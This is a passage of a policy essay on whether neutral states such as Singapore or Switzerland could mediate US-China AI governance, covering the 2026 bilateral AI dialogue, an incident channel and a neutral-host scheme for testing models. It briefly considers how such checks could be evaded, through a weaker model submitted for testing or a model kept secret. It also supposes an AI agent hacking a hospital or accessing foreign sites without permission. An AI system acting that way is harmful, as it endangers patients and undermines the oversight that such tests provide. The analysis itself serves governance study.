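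She directed her criticism at Washington and announced no penalty for the nine. China prefers to offer an alternative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai and presents as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. Joining it would not prevent a country from also belonging to Pax Silica. The two offers are unequal, though, because the United States controls access to the best chips, while China mostly offers open models, training and a seat in an organisation it would host.

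Neutrality has given states little protection from economic pressure. In August 2025 the Trump administration put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, compared with 15% on most goods from the EU, and Switzerland got the same rate only after three months of negotiation. The dispute was about trade, and Washington didn't ask the Swiss to change sides on anything. But it shows that being a useful host gives a country little leverage when an American president wants something else from it.

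### Washington and Beijing talk directly

The strongest evidence against the need for a neutral state is that the United States and China have discussed AI directly. In September 2026 their trade negotiators met in the United States for an eighth round of talks, which included the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on the 24th, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the two sides. The 2024 meeting in Geneva belonged to a separate process that Biden and Xi had agreed to.

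The day after the ministry's announcement, Trump and Xi finished a summit in Washington. The White House published two results on AI: a continuing dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a "communication channel" for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two, so this time the governments' accounts match, apart from the name. Neither account mentions any other country. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents also met in Beijing in May and in Shenzhen in November, and plan to meet in Miami in December, so all four meetings are in the United States or China.

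In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to avoid misunderstandings between their systems (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). These aims overlap a good deal with the first and third areas of the Singapore Consensus. Officials may have read the Consensus, but there is no evidence that they took the aims from it.

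After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

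The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. It isn't yet clear whether it took place, and a single round wouldn't reveal much anyway.

The United States and China have agreed on little of substance so far. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to make concessions (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

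The incident channel also needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The breach of the Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold if it had happened in China, but not Chan's.

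A bilateral channel between the United States and China does nothing for third countries. If an American AI agent hacks a Kenyan hospital, the United States could meet every obligation to China without ever telling Kenya. Non-bloc states therefore need their own reporting laws and agreements, even if the two powers eventually handle their own incidents well.

Direct talks can also stop. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and most stayed closed until Biden and Xi met in November 2023. An AI incident during a similar break would be more dangerous than one when relations are good. Triolo thinks the new channel could stay useful at times of tension if both sides can protect sensitive information, but this can't be tested until they quarrel. If the channel failed then,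 a third state that had kept in touch with both would be a useful substitute.

The evidence from 2026 therefore shows that rivals do not need a neutral state to start talking about AI. It is less relevant to whether they would want one for a task that requires more trust than talking.

### Could a neutral state check an agreement?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty to postpone superintelligence would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs. Much of the draft covers verification, because the parties wouldn't trust each other. The countries that have the chips would therefore control the rules about them. Other countries would mostly join, accept the limits and help enforce them.

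A neutral state could be given a narrower job under such a treaty, or under a more modest agreement to test models for dangerous abilities. Suppose each power wants to know that the other's newest model can't run a cyberattack by itself. The check might go like this:

1. The two governments agree on the tests and on exactly what the testers may report, perhaps only a pass or a fail.
2. Experts from both sides inspect a set of computers in the neutral country and confirm that nothing can send data out.
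3. The developer installs its model there, and the neutral country's evaluators run the tests.
4. The evaluators report the agreed result to both governments, and everyone watches as they erase the machines.

Neutrality would help ease one fear about this scheme, that the host will pass a model's secrets to the rival. But legal neutrality is poor reassurance, because the CIA long owned an encryption company in neutral Switzerland. The fear that a spy will steal the model is just as serious, and easing it depends on how good the host's security is. Moving the model abroad would also require permission under export controls, and in 2026 the US government was unwilling to let even British testers see some American models before its own officials had.

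Two further problems would arise with any host. A developer could submit a weaker version of the model than the one it uses at home. Anthropic's partners had a stronger version of Mythos than the one the British institute first tested, though no one alleged bad faith. A government could also keep a model secret. The neutral evaluators would catch neither problem unless they could also inspect data centres or developers' records, which is a much larger concession.

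The two powers might prefer a mixed team to a neutral one, with some evaluators from an American ally and others chosen by Beijing. Each side would then have someone it trusted on the team, as it did on the commission that supervised the Korean armistice. That commission's later troubles are a reason for caution, since a divided team can argue about what it has seen. But a mixed team would let Britain or Japan contribute their skill without anyone pretending they were neutral.

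The incident channel offers neutral and allied states a smaller opening. If an American agent damaged a Chinese hospital, Washington would tell Beijing it was an accident, whether or not it was. An outside team that could read the agent's logs and explain what it had been trying to do might be more convincing than either government. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and an outside team would be most useful in telling the two apart. The team would need people who have examined many agents' logs. Britain and Singapore have some such people, but Switzerland hasn't yet shown that it does.

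### Neutrality, skill and reputation

Neutral states often have other qualities that make them useful. Singapore and Switzerland are rich and well governed and have many scientists, so they might be popular hosts even if they had an American military base. The table compares seven states on the points that are easiest to establish.

| State | Defence treaty with the United States | Founded the testing network | Signed the Call for Control at launch | Clearest sign of acceptance in AI diplomacy |
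|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Experts from both powers came to its 2025 meeting |
| Switzerland | No | No | No | The powers' officials held AI talks in Geneva in 2024 |
| India | No | No | No | Both powers endorsed its 2026 declaration |
| UAE | No | No | Yes | None known from both powers |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | None known from both powers |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Both powers signed at Bletchley |
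| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | China agreed to an AI dialogue in 2026 |

None of the three middle columns separates the states that the great powers have accepted from the others. Kenya appears to have the right profile, with no American defence treaty and a place in the testing network, but neither power is known to have asked it for anything. Money is a likely reason. A single summit is cheap for a rich country, but the years of testing and diplomacy that make a state's invitations worth accepting are expensive even for a rich country.

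Australia is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that neutrality is essential. It is a close military ally of the United States and was an early member of Pax Silica. In November 2026, days after the Chinese foreign ministry had complained about exclusive circles, Prime Minister Albanese met Li Qiang in Beijing and they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and use (聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*). They also discussed trade and the climate, and the dialogue may have been a small part of a broader improvement in relations. The dialogue doesn't commit China to letting Australians check anything, but it is a formal channel between the two governments on AI, and Australia's alliance with the United States didn't prevent it.

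Skill seems to matter at least as much with companies. When Singapore signed the Call, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that cooperation had to rest on practical work, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. She was also pleased that OpenAI had highlighted Singapore's AI Safety Institute in an article on safety standards. Praise from a developer is a weak measure of influence, and a minister will naturally repeat it. Still, OpenAI has some reason to care about the quality of Singapore's tests and none to care whether the country belongs to an alliance.

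With so few cases, even a real effect of neutrality would be hard to detect. Suppose that a neutral host has a two-in-three chance of getting both powers to sign and an allied host has a one-in-three chance. India's success would then be only twice as likely if neutrality mattered as if it didn't. Raising that ratio to sixteen to one would require four successful neutral hosts in a row. At one summit a year, that would take until 2029, and by then the American and Chinese governments might have changed their positions on AI several times for reasons unrelated to the host.
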